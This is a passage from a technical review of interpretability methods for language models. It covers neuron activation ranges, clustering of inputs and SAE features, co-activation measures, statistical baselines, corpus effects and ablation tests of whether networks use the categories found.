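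Activation and meaning can still be linked in some cases despite dispersion. In *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) looked for segments of a neuron's activation values that correspond to groups of related tokens. They call a neuron's ability to separate tokens in this way intra-neuronal attention, which is unrelated to the attention mechanism of transformers. They found a link that they describe as "tenuous", and only among tokens with very high activations.

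*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* reports that the average activations of two groups of related tokens hardly differ when both are fairly low, and differ more when at least one is high. Even then, the groups are mixed together along the activation scale instead of occupying separate segments. The tokens within a segment are not very alike, though they are somewhat more alike in segments with higher activation.

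That last result resembles categorical convergence and has the same weakness. Without a comparison with random directions, the weak link at high activations may reflect the geometry of the embeddings rather than a category that the neuron has separated.

### Whether the results conflict

Haider and colleagues report that concepts occupy distinct ranges, while *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* reports that sub-categories do not form continuous segments. The latter paper cites the former finding without treating it as a contradiction. The studies measured different things in different places, as the table shows.

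| | NeuronLens | Studies by Pichat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Coordinate of the hidden state | Feed-forward unit |
| Layers | Mostly near the output | 0 and 1 of GPT-2 XL |
| Source of each value | One labelled text or passage | One token, averaged over contexts |
| Values included | All values for each class | The 100 tokens with the highest averages |
| Categories | Human labels | Groups of tokens, compared by their embeddings |
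| Criterion | Different distributions, and selective damage when masked | One continuous stretch of values per category |

The results agree where the designs are most similar. Haider and colleagues found little separation between classes in GPT-2's early layers, as we would expect from the dispersion result. They also tested masking in every layer on the Emotions dataset, with 20% of the neurons. In layer 7, range masking reduced accuracy by an average of 0.36 on the target emotion and 0.43 on the other emotions. For one emotion, masking its own ranges raised its accuracy by 0.10 and reduced accuracy on the others by 0.55. The damage was clearly selective only in layer 12, where accuracy fell by 0.57 on the target and 0.045 on the others.

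The criteria also differ in strictness. Neuron 1 would meet NeuronLens's criterion, because fruit and tools have distinct bell curves with different means, but it would fail Pichat and colleagues' criterion, because fruit and tool words alternate through much of the middle of the ranking. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from describing two overlapping curves as two ranges. Both groups' data are compatible with neurons whose average activation differs between categories but whose individual activations overlap.

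Pichat and colleagues could not have found separate ranges at moderate activations, because their core tokens leave out the categories that activate the neuron moderately, just as a list of neuron 1's highest values leaves out nearly all fruit words. Dispersion among the highest activations is therefore no evidence against separate ranges lower down. However, averaging over contexts makes each token's values less noisy, which should make ranges easier to find. Their absence among the core tokens therefore makes the negative result somewhat stronger.

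The labels in NeuronLens are tied to what the model is about to output. At the last token of a classification prompt, the final layers compute the next word, "Sports" or "Business", and in the punctuation tests they compute the mark itself. Separate distributions at that point may reflect different outputs more than different categories of input. In layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 XL, the activations mostly reflect the latest input token. A fair test of whether neurons divide categories by range would use the same labelled words in every layer of one model, record all their activations, and report how many words inside each category's range belong to other categories.

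## Grouping inputs or neurons by their activation patterns

Two categories that overlap on each individual neuron can still be far apart when many neurons are considered together. Clustering uses this by comparing whole activation patterns, the rows of the table, and grouping similar ones without labels. Similar methods can group the columns, putting together neurons or SAE features that are active on the same inputs.

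### Clustering inputs

Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, cluster the images that a classifier treats alike. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the images through the network and record one layer.
2. If the layer is convolutional, each unit produces a grid of values, one for each position in the image. Replace the grid with a summary such as its mean, so that a dog at the top of a picture counts the same as a dog at the bottom.
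3. Divide each unit's values by its largest absolute value over all the images.
4. Cluster the resulting patterns by Euclidean distance.
5. Describe each cluster by its images and by the average and spread of each unit's values.

Step 3 keeps units with large values from dominating the distances. Bäuerle and colleagues divide by the maximum because this leaves zero at zero, which they take to mean that a feature is absent. Keeping zero fixed makes the patterns easier to read but doesn't affect the clusters, since subtracting a constant from a unit's activations doesn't change Euclidean distances. However, the maximum depends on a single image. If one image drives a unit to 100 and all the others stay below 2, the others end up below 0.02 and the unit barely affects the distances between them.

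The choice of summary in step 2 can change the categories. In an early layer of the image classifier Inception V3, taking each unit's highest value gave one cluster that mixed pictures on artificial white backgrounds with other pictures that had bright areas. Taking the mean gave three clusters of white-background pictures. Using both the mean and the standard deviation put most of the white-background pictures in a single cluster.

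Some researchers reduce the patterns further, to two dimensions, and look for groups by eye. Bäuerle and colleagues avoid this because it discards a lot of information and leaves the viewer to decide where one group ends and the next begins.

Clusters can reveal categories that nobody would have thought to test. In a late layer of ResNet50 V2, another image classifier, one cluster contained pictures of people holding fish. Almost all the training pictures of tench show someone holding the fish, so the network may have learned to recognise the person along with the fish.

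In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered words in context and called the resulting groups latent concepts. They recorded BERT's activation pattern for each occurrence of a word in 250,000 sentences of news. Because their clustering method needs about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 patterns, they kept only about 210,000 of the 5 million tokens. They dropped function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, so the clusters describe fairly rare words.

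Three annotators looked at 279 of the 1,000 clusters in BERT's final layer and judged 243 of them (87%) to be meaningful. The standard was loose, since a shared suffix, a capital letter or a position in the sentence was enough. Still, many clusters reflected fine distinctions of meaning. One contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and another contained those used for sums of money. Part-of-speech labels don't capture this difference, and only 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech. Another cluster contained "housekeeper" and "Nanny" along with "Moms" and "Granny", even where the sentence didn't indicate anyone's sex.

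Dalvi and colleagues don't mention normalising the activations. This matters because Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few neurons dominate distances in BERT's later layers. Standardising each neuron and clustering the same patterns again would show how many of the 1,000 groups depend on those few neurons.

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses the same procedure to explain a classifier's predictions. It also clusters the activation pattern of the token that represents the whole sentence, so a cluster can contain words, sentences or both. Each occurrence of a word has its own pattern, so different uses of "trump" can end up in different clusters.

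### What the algorithm favours

K-means chooses a fixed number of centroids to minimize the sum of squared distances from each input to its nearest centroid. Dalvi and colleagues used Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering. It starts with every input in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the sum of squared distances from each input to its own cluster's centroid. Both methods assign every input to a cluster and may split a large category before they separate a small one.

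Suppose neuron 1's activations have a mean of 2.0 over 1,000 fruit words and 5.0 over 10 tool words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. The means are six standard deviations apart, yet k-means with two clusters would split the fruit words roughly in half and put the tool words with the higher half, because this gives a smaller sum of squared distances to the cluster means (about 160) than separating fruit from tools (about 250). Ward's method would make the same mistake if it had reached three clusters consisting of the lower fruit words, the higher fruit words and the tools. Merging the tools with the higher fruit words would add about 66 to the sum, while merging the two halves of the fruit would add about 159.

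Density clustering finds regions where inputs lie close together, surrounded by emptier space. Bäuerle and colleagues use a version called HDBSCAN, partly because they don't have to choose the number of clusters in advance. It could find the ten tool words if they were close enough together. Otherwise it would treat them as noise, leaving them without a category. In Inception V3, some images belonged to clusters from the early layers onwards, while others joined one only in late layers.

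Unlike these methods, mixtures of factor analyzers describe how each cluster spreads around its centre, by fitting a centroid and a few directions of variation to each cluster.

### Choosing the number of clusters

Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 clusters by trial and error. They tried to limit both clusters with over 1,000 tokens, which would merge distinct concepts, and clusters with fewer than five different words, which would split concepts up. They also tried two standard methods for choosing the number of clusters and found both unreliable.

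The elbow method plots the sum of squared distances against the number of clusters and picks the number at the bend, after which extra clusters reduce the sum only slightly. If categories are nested, as gulls are within birds and birds within animals, the plot may have no clear bend.

The silhouette method compares an input's average distance a to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

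s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A silhouette near 1 means the input clearly belongs to its cluster. With many neurons, the silhouette can be close to zero even for well-separated groups. Suppose 768 independent neurons each have a variance of 1 within each group, and two groups are five standard deviations apart in one direction. They overlap by only about 1% in that direction. But two inputs from the same group are typically 39.2 apart and two from different groups 39.5 apart, because the other 767 directions contribute so much to both distances. The silhouette is then only 0.008, so a researcher might conclude there are no groups.

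There may also be no correct number of clusters. When the annotators considered 187 clusters together with their nearest neighbours in Ward's tree, they judged that 142 of the pairs also formed a meaningful group. One such pair was percentages and sums of money. BERT would seem to have a single category of decimal numbers if there were fewer clusters, and two categories if there were more. Both descriptions are accurate at their own level of detail, so a claim about how many categories a network has needs to include the level.

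HDBSCAN requires users to choose other settings instead of the number of clusters. Bäuerle and colleagues kept the default minimum of five images per cluster and used the smallest clusters in the tree. They generally found more and finer clusters for the same network when they supplied more images.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) ran k-means on a much larger scale, with 512 to 131,072 clusters and about 90 million texts from collections used to train embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. As the number of clusters grew, the average cluster necessarily shrank, from about 175,000 texts to fewer than 700. The broad clusters also disappeared, while larger SAEs kept about as many broad features as smaller ones and added narrow ones. K-means puts each text in exactly one cluster, so a text about hash browns can't belong to both a food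 cluster and a potato cluster, whereas several SAE features can be active for the same text. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is only descriptive, because the settings of both methods limit how common their categories can be.

### Comparing neurons and features by their inputs

To group neurons or SAE features, we need a measure of how closely two columns of the table agree. For ordinary neurons, a natural choice is the Pearson correlation of their activations over the same inputs, as for neurons 2 and 3 in the first table.

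SAE features are zero for most inputs, so we can also count how often two features are active together. Here are invented counts for features A and B over 10,000 passages of text.

| | B active | B inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A inactive | 20 | 9,880 | 9,900 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

If the features were independent, we would expect them to be active together in 100 · 80 / 10,000 = 0.8 passages, far fewer than 60. We call the four cells a = 60, b = 40, c = 20 and d = 9,880, and their total N. The next table applies five common measures, each of which turns such counts into a single score, to this pair and two others. In the second pair, both features are active in half of the passages, independently of each other. In the third, one feature is active in 1,000 passages and the other in 10, all of them among the 1,000.

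| Measure | Formula | A and B | Common and independent | One inside the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | (a + d) / N | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Jaccard | a / (a + b + c) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Dice | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Overlap coefficient | a / min(a + b, a + c) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Phi | (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

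Simple matching is nearly useless for rare features because it counts passages in which neither feature is active. Two features that were each active in 100 passages, but never in the same one, would score 0.98. Phi is the Pearson correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, and it is the only one of the five measures that is always zero for independent features. The overlap coefficient is the best at detecting when one feature's inputs are a subset of another's, as might happen with a potato feature and a food feature. Phi is low for such pairs because the features differ so much in frequency. Unlike correlation of the original activations, all five measures ignore how strongly a feature is active and depend on the threshold for calling it active.

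Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared these five measures on an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and counted two features as active together if both exceeded a threshold somewhere in the same block. They clustered the features by each measure, then tested how well the clusters matched the features' directions in activation space. Phi gave the best match. With two clusters, one contained features active mostly on code and mathematics, and the other features active on English prose.

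The match with phi was 954 standard deviations better than with shuffled labels. This shows that the relationship is real but not that it is strong, because with so many features even a modest match would be many standard deviations above chance. Phi was also best only in the sense that it agreed most with the features' directions. The overlap coefficient might be more useful for finding broad features that contain narrow ones.

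The length of the block affects what the clusters mean. Features for onions and frying pans would often be active in the same 256 tokens, because recipes mention both, but rarely on the same token. Features for "lorry" and "truck" might rarely be active in the same block, because British and American writers use different words. Counting by block therefore groups features by topic. To test whether two features are active on the same inputs, we need to compare them token by token.

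### Features with similar descriptions

Researchers usually refer to an SAE feature by a short description written by a language model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested whether features with similar descriptions behave alike. It used public SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. More than 150 of these features have descriptions that mention coffee.

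Some features fit their descriptions well. The layer-18 feature for "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more active the more relevant a sentence was to coffee. Ronge and colleagues also used steering, which strengthens or weakens a feature while the model writes. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" with "a margarita", but it wrote about coffee when they strengthened this feature.

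Layer 18 has four other coffee features. For each of the five, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to match its description, such as "Latte art" and "Barista" for the feature about cafés. They recorded how strongly each feature activated on each set of terms, after rescaling the activations to make them comparable. If the descriptions distinguish the features, each set should activate its own feature most strongly.

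| Description of the feature | Its activation on its own terms | Most active feature on those terms |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | Coffee-related experiences (3.38) |
| Coffee and related terms | 2.02 | The same feature |
| Coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | Cafés and coffee culture (1.81) |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | The same feature |
| Coffee's cultural significance | 1.09 | Coffee and related terms (4.16) |

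Only two of the five sets activated their own feature most, and we would expect one by chance. The test is small, and it is unfair to the wine-and-coffee feature because the terms appeared without context. That feature is active after "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone. Its description is wrong in a different way, because it names the usual drinks but not the phrasing that activates the feature.

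Three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, have the same description, "references to coffee". The first two are active on coffee terms in a passage about a café. The layer-29 feature isn't active on "coffee" there, but is active on the letters "coff" in "coffeeshop" and "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model wrote that the people at a funeral lowered a "casket" instead of a "coffin".

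The three features also had different effects when used for steering. With a coefficient of 5, the layer-6 feature reduced the text about a favourite drink to little more than repetitions of "coffee", the layer-19 feature produced fluent text about coffee, and the layer-29 feature left the drink as a margarita. At 10, the layer-29 feature also produced fluent text about coffee. Activations grow larger in later layers, so the same coefficient may have less effect there. This may explain part of the difference in steering, but it can't explain why one feature is active on "coffin" and another is not.

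Ronge and colleagues present these cases as examples and don't estimate how common they are. The cases do show that a shared description is poor evidence of a shared neural category, and that features with different descriptions can still belong to the same category. If two features are in the same layer, we can measure how much the inputs that activate them overlap by running both over a large corpus and computing phi or a correlation.

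### Matching features from different training texts

Peng and colleagues compared features in this way, without relying on descriptions. Their theory is that an embedding model builds each vector f(x) by adding a few directions from a large fixed set:

f(x) = Σ z_i(x) · a_i

Here a_i is the direction of the i-th "atomic" feature and z_i(x) is its strength in text x, which is nonzero for only a few features. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE too small to contain every atomic feature will still recover the most frequent ones. Two SAEs trained on different sets of texts should therefore share the features that are frequent in both sets.

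To test this, they trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of text, for each of two embedding models, Google's Gemini and Nvidia's Nemotron. For each pair of SAEs, they computed the correlations between the features' activations over one of the collections. They then paired features one to one, and counted a pair as a match if its correlation was at least 0.7. Between 22% and 49% of features had a match for Gemini, and between 29% and 61% for Nemotron.

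Two features can have a correlation of 0.7 and still disagree considerably. If each is active on 100 texts out of 10,000, and we ignore differences in strength, they reach 0.7 when they share about 70 texts. Features A and B in the earlier example would have a correlation of 0.67, just below 0.7. The five collections overlap, because one is the full set and the others are parts of it. Two pairs of collections have no texts in common. One pair separates datasets built from Wikipedia from the rest, and the other divides the datasets at random.

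Some features would fail to match even if the texts were the same. Peng and colleagues retrained three of their Gemini SAEs on the same texts from a different random start, then matched features by the cosine similarity of their directions, using a threshold of 0.7. The share of features with a match fell from 87% with 4,096 features to 54% with 32,768. Differences between the collections therefore explain only part of the mismatch at 16,384 features.

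Between 26% and 59% of features matched across collections by direction, compared with at most 15% of principal components. Principal components are a rather easy baseline to beat. A small change in the data can rotate two components with similar variances into each other, so one would expect few matches. K-means centroids from the same collections would be a harder test, because they might also be stable if the texts form the same clusters in every collection.

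The size of an SAE also affects its categories. Peng and colleagues found a feature for words beginning with "a" in a Gemini SAE with 512 features. It was active on 96% of words beginning with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 features, the corresponding feature was active on only 24% of them, because a separate feature was active on most "ab" words instead. With 131,072 features, the figure was 95%. "Words beginning with a" would be a natural description of all three features, but it would be wrong for most "ab" words in the 2,048-feature SAE. The drop disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many features per text as the largest, so it may come from that limit more than from the number of features.

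Common features are the most likely to reappear when the SAE's size changes, as the theory predicts. SAEs agree much less across the two embedding models than within one. Of the 131,072 features in the largest SAE for each model, about 11,000 (8%) matched across models at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) at 0.5. The matches include features for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch. For most of the others, a description fitted to one SAE may name a category that another SAE or another model does not have. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, and suggest testing the hidden layers of language models next.

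## Testing whether a category is real and whether the network uses it

A group of inputs can look like a neural category by chance, because of the texts a researcher happened to use, or because almost any group from one end of activation space would look coherent. A group that passes checks for all three may still have no effect on what the network does. The simplest tests need only new inputs or a second calculation, while the most demanding require changing the activations as the network runs.

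### New inputs

Suppose a researcher records 6,400 neurons for 20 fruit words and 20 tool words, picks the neuron with the highest AUROC, and plots its values for the same 40 words. Even if no neuron responds to the difference between fruits and tools, the best of 6,400 independent neurons will typically have an AUROC of a little over 0.8, and the plot will show two fairly distinct humps. With 50 words per group, the best AUROC will still be about 0.71. On new words, the chosen neuron's AUROC will average 0.5.

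The error is to use the same words to select the neuron and to measure how well it separates the groups. The fix is to select the neuron on one half of the words and measure it on the other. If the category isn't real, AUROC falls to about 0.5 on the second half. A smaller fall is normal even for a real category, because the top-ranked neuron's score on the first half is usually partly due to chance.

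The split should be by word, not by occurrence. If "plum" is in both halves, a neuron that responds only to "plum" and "pear" can be mistaken for a fruit neuron.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used separate inputs in this way to look for neurons that respond to language. Their neurons are coordinates of the hidden state after each of a model's blocks, of which Llama 3 8B has 131,072. They ran 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words through each model and computed for every neuron

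t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation over sentences, and m₂ and s₂ are those over non-words. They called the 1% of neurons with the highest t language-selective, then recorded these neurons on new sentences and non-words. They added scrambled sentences, which have real words but no grammar, and nonsense sentences, which have grammar but invented words. The neurons' responses followed roughly the same order as those of the brain's language areas, which respond most to sentences and least to scrambled non-words. The neurons also responded more to sentences than to arithmetic, C++ code or random characters. Randomly chosen neurons had a different profile.

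### Testing thousands of neurons at once

A p-value below 0.05 means that a difference at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the groups didn't really differ. If none of 6,400 neurons really differ between the groups, about 320 (5%) will still have such a p-value. A paper that reports 400 "fruit neurons" among 6,400 at this threshold may therefore have found very few real ones. Testing all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would produce about 15,360 false findings if there were no real differences.

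The strictest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0000078. This keeps the probability of even one false finding below 5%, but it misses many weak effects. A milder correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those we keep. We sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 · k / 6,400, and keep the first k neurons. To keep 640 neurons, for example, the 640th p-value must be at most 0.005. If no neuron responded to the difference, only about 32 would have p-values that low, which is 5% of 640.

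AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this second correction when they measured how selective each layer is. But selecting the top 1% of neurons uses no significance threshold. It returns 1,311 neurons for Llama 3 8B whatever the two sets of inputs are, and even if there were no real difference between the responses to the two sets, nearly all of those neurons would have p-values below about 0.01. Being in the top 1% is therefore no evidence that a neuron is selective, and the evidence has to come from new inputs or from an intervention.

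The figure of 320 is also only an average. Neurons in a layer are often correlated, so an accidental difference between two word lists affects many of them at once. One pair of lists might produce 50 false findings and another 1,000.

### Three baselines

Shuffling the labels takes care of these correlations. We assign the labels "fruit" and "tool" to the words at random, repeat the whole procedure, including the selection of the best neuron, and note its AUROC. After 999 shuffles, the p-value is

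p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real result) / 1,000

If nine shuffles do so, p = 0.01. Shuffling doesn't change the activations, so the shuffled results contain the same correlations as the real one.

A result that beats shuffled labels shows only that the labels are related to something in the activations. That could be something other than the category, since fruit words may be longer than tool words, rarer, or more likely to end in "-berry". Other baselines can rule out these explanations.

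| Baseline | What it keeps | Result if the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations and their correlations | Random groups separate as well as fruit and tools |
| Random directions | The shape of activation space | A random direction has as coherent a category as the neuron |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the input tokens | The category is there before any training |

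The GPT-2 XL studies of categorical convergence lack a baseline of random directions. An untrained network can also do surprisingly well, because words that share tokens start with shared vectors. Heap and colleagues found that random models can match trained ones on common SAE quality measures.

Shani and colleagues studied 57 versions of the language model OLMo-7B saved during training, the earliest of which is close to an untrained baseline. Agreement between the model's clusters and human categories was near zero after 1,000 training steps and about 0.45 after 100,000, then rose only slowly over the next 450,000. The earliest version had already seen about 4 billion tokens, so it isn't strictly untrained, but the near-zero score makes it unlikely that the later agreement comes from the model's architecture or from the spelling of the words.

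Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, compared neurons with random directions. Their neurons were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final layer at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence. For a neuron or a random direction, they took the ten sentences with the highest values in one corpus. Two annotators looked for something the sentences had in common, without knowing whether they were seeing top sentences or ten random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences.

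In this test, BERT's neurons were not noticeably more meaningful than random directions. Comparing the neurons only with random sentences would have missed this and led to the conclusion that the neurons have meanings. With 25 sets from neurons and 33 from random directions, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two, but not one as large as the gap between 80% and 14%.

### Changing the corpus

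The better-known result from Bolukbasi and colleagues is that a neuron can seem to represent different things in different texts. They used 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and novels. The Quora questions with the highest values on neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, people took documents and business cards out of briefcases and pockets. Each list alone would have supported a confident description of the neuron, but the three descriptions have nothing in common. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources.

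Two properties of BERT explain most of this illusion. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and to share a topic. The four corpora also occupy different regions, so each has different sentences at its edge. A simple linear classifier could tell these regions apart with high accuracy. A few unusual sentences also contribute, since the most remote 1% of Quora questions fill 48% of all places in the top tens. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed these sentences.

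Some directions in BERT seem to keep a meaning in all four corpora. The researchers sorted the sentences into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. This would happen by chance for 1.7% of pairs of a neuron and a word. It happened for 23 to 30% of pairs within a single corpus, but the trend went the same way in all four for only about 1.6%, so most patterns from one corpus don't carry over. That is still more than the roughly 0.06% that the rates within each corpus would predict if the corpora were unrelated. The words with the most consistent trends were mainly common ones such as "can", "is" and "was", along with the quotation mark.

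The study covers one small model and mainly its last layer, and later work has only partly addressed the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because it studies neurons that predict a particular next token, and because each set of top prompts comes from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. It acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its maximum in only one kind of text. Mixing corpora is also a weaker check than comparing them, because a description can fit the mixture but fail in one of its parts. Peng and colleagues compared corpora by matching SAE features between them, and many features had no match.

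A change of corpus can make activation ranges misclassify inputs even if the ranking of the inputs stays the same. Suppose the activation of neuron 1 in the running example is 0.5 higher for every word in news reports than in recipes. Its AUROC is still 0.92, but the mean for fruit words is now 2.5, the old cutoff between fruit and tools, so half of the fruit words count as tools. A study of ranges should therefore fit them on one corpus and report how many inputs they classify correctly in another.

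### Agreement with human categories

A different kind of check compares the categories with those that people use. Shani and colleagues sorted their 1,049 items with k-means, using as many clusters as there were human categories, and measured the match with adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (average entropy − expected MI)

MI is the mutual information, in bits, between an item's cluster and its human category. The entropy is the number of bits needed to name the cluster or the category, and the average is of these two entropies. The expected MI is the MI that random clusters would have with the categories by chance. Correcting for it matters when there are many small groups. For 1,049 items in 34 equal groups, the entropy is 5.1 bits and the expected MI is roughly 0.9 bits, so random clusters would score about 0.17 instead of 0 without the correction.

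BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 in its best layer, which matched or beat models 100 times its size. Word2Vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) came close to the best scores of recent language models, although they give each word only a single vector, based on the words it occurs with. A score of 0.55 therefore suggests real structure, but a model doesn't have to be large to reach it.

Shani and colleagues computed the cosine between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". They correlated the ranking of these cosines with the ranking of people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT's static embeddings and below 0.15 for most GPT-type models. The layers with the best clusters matched people's ratings less closely than the static embeddings did.

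They conclude that models capture the boundaries of categories but not their internal structure. But the weak correlations may come partly from the measure. According to prototype theory, a typical bird is close to the centre of the birds. The word "bird" need not be at that centre, since people use it in different sentences from "robin" and "penguin". The cosine is also sensitive to the dominant neurons that Timkey and van Schijndel found. Repeating the test with standardised neurons and distances to each category's centroid would show how much of the gap remains.

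They also claim that models compress categories more efficiently than people do. Their score adds the number of bits needed to identify an item's cluster to the average squared distance between items and their centroids. This comparison favours the models because their clusters come from k-means, which minimizes those distances. In the same embeddings, k-means clusters will nearly always have smaller distances than an equal number of groups that people drew up for other reasons.

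A neural category can be real even if it doesn't match a human one. For example, BERT's separate clusters for percentages and sums of money match no standard part of speech, but they may be useful for predicting text. A low score for agreement with human labels is therefore evidence that the network lacks our category of fruit, but not that it lacks categories altogether.

### Removing selective neurons

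To test whether the network uses a category, researchers intervene on the network, because none of the tests so far can show this. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing neurons or replacing their values and measuring how performance changes.

One might expect the neurons that best distinguish the classes to matter most. Morcos and colleagues questioned this in 2018. They measured the class selectivity of units in image classifiers as

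selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is a unit's mean activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its mean for all other classes. Highly selective units, which are also the easiest to interpret, were not necessarily more important for the task than unselective ones.

The formula may explain some of this. Neuron 1's selectivity is only (3.0 − 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.2, even though it separates fruit from tools well. A unit with means of 0.1 and 0 has the highest possible selectivity, 1, but it is hardly ever active and removing it would change very little.

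In 2020, *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* compared each unit's selectivity with how removing it affected accuracy on each class, using three small networks that classified handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. A unit's activation level, its selectivity and the effect of removing it were each insufficient on their own to show how important the unit was. In the digit network, removing units at random reduced recognition of 7 the most and 3 the least, even though both digits were equally easy to separate from the others. The paper suggests that the network may have represented 3 more redundantly.

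Redundancy limits what ablating any single neuron can show. If a network combines four independent neurons like neuron 1, its error rate is 2.3%. Removing one raises it to only 4.2%, although any one of the four could classify 84% of the words correctly alone. With dozens of such neurons, the effect of removing one would be too small to measure. Because a small effect doesn't show that a neuron is unused, later studies have mostly removed whole groups of neurons.

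AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the neurons they had identified as language-selective from ten models. The intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Mistral-7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" without the top 1% of language-selective neurons, but still wrote the usual ending when the same number of random neurons were removed instead. Removing the top 0.125%, about 164 neurons in Llama 3 8B, clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while removing as many random neurons had little effect.

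The effect is large and appeared in all ten models. However, the selected neurons may also have larger activations or sit in more sensitive layers than the random ones, so a fairer comparison would use random neurons with the same layers and activation sizes. It is also unclear whether the damage is specific to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without these neurons can't understand its instructions, and so fails at any task posed in words.

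*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a similar comparison for parts of speech. Removing the key neurons for verbs distorted 46.3% of verbs, while removing random neurons distorted 4.5%. The figures were 59.2% and 4.1% for adjectives, and 22.3% and 4.9% for nouns. A stricter test would remove the verb neurons and measure the damage to nouns.

### When selection by contrast fails

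The same method works less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. To locate theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, they contrasted stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing the selected neurons had the expected effect in only three of ten models for arithmetic and four of ten for theory of mind.

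In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. They removed the 1% of neurons with the highest activations, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%. Removing the top neurons did not lower scores significantly more than the controls did on any of the six benchmarks. On a mathematics benchmark, removing the bottom neurons did significantly more harm than removing the top ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing neurons selected with arithmetic did more damage than removing neurons selected with stories about beliefs.

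The intervention failed, for which there are at least two possible reasons besides the absence of a category. First, the belief contrast uses only ten stories of each kind. At that sample size, a neuron as good as neuron 1 would have a t of about 4.5, but among 131,072 neurons with no real difference, about 20 would exceed that value by chance. With 240 examples per group, its t would be about 22, far above what chance would produce. Second, the control is less neutral than it seems. Coordinates of the hidden state can be negative, so if the neurons with the "lowest" activations are those with large negative values, setting them to zero is a drastic change.

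Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead. They studied 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each feed-forward neuron, they estimated

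effect ≈ (activation on the altered problem − activation on the original) · gradient

where the gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for one answer over the other changes with the neuron's activation. A neuron with very different activations on the two problems scores zero if the answer doesn't depend on it.

They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the altered problems, and tested the model on the other tasks. The table shows the average fall in accuracy.

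| Neurons chosen for | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The researchers chose the neurons on one task and measured the damage on another, so selection on the same data can't explain this. Comparing the columns also reveals more than a comparison with random neurons, because it shows which abilities the neurons matter for. Language neurons hardly affected reasoning here, unlike in AlKhamissi and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because Han and colleagues altered far fewer neurons and chose them for fine points of grammar.

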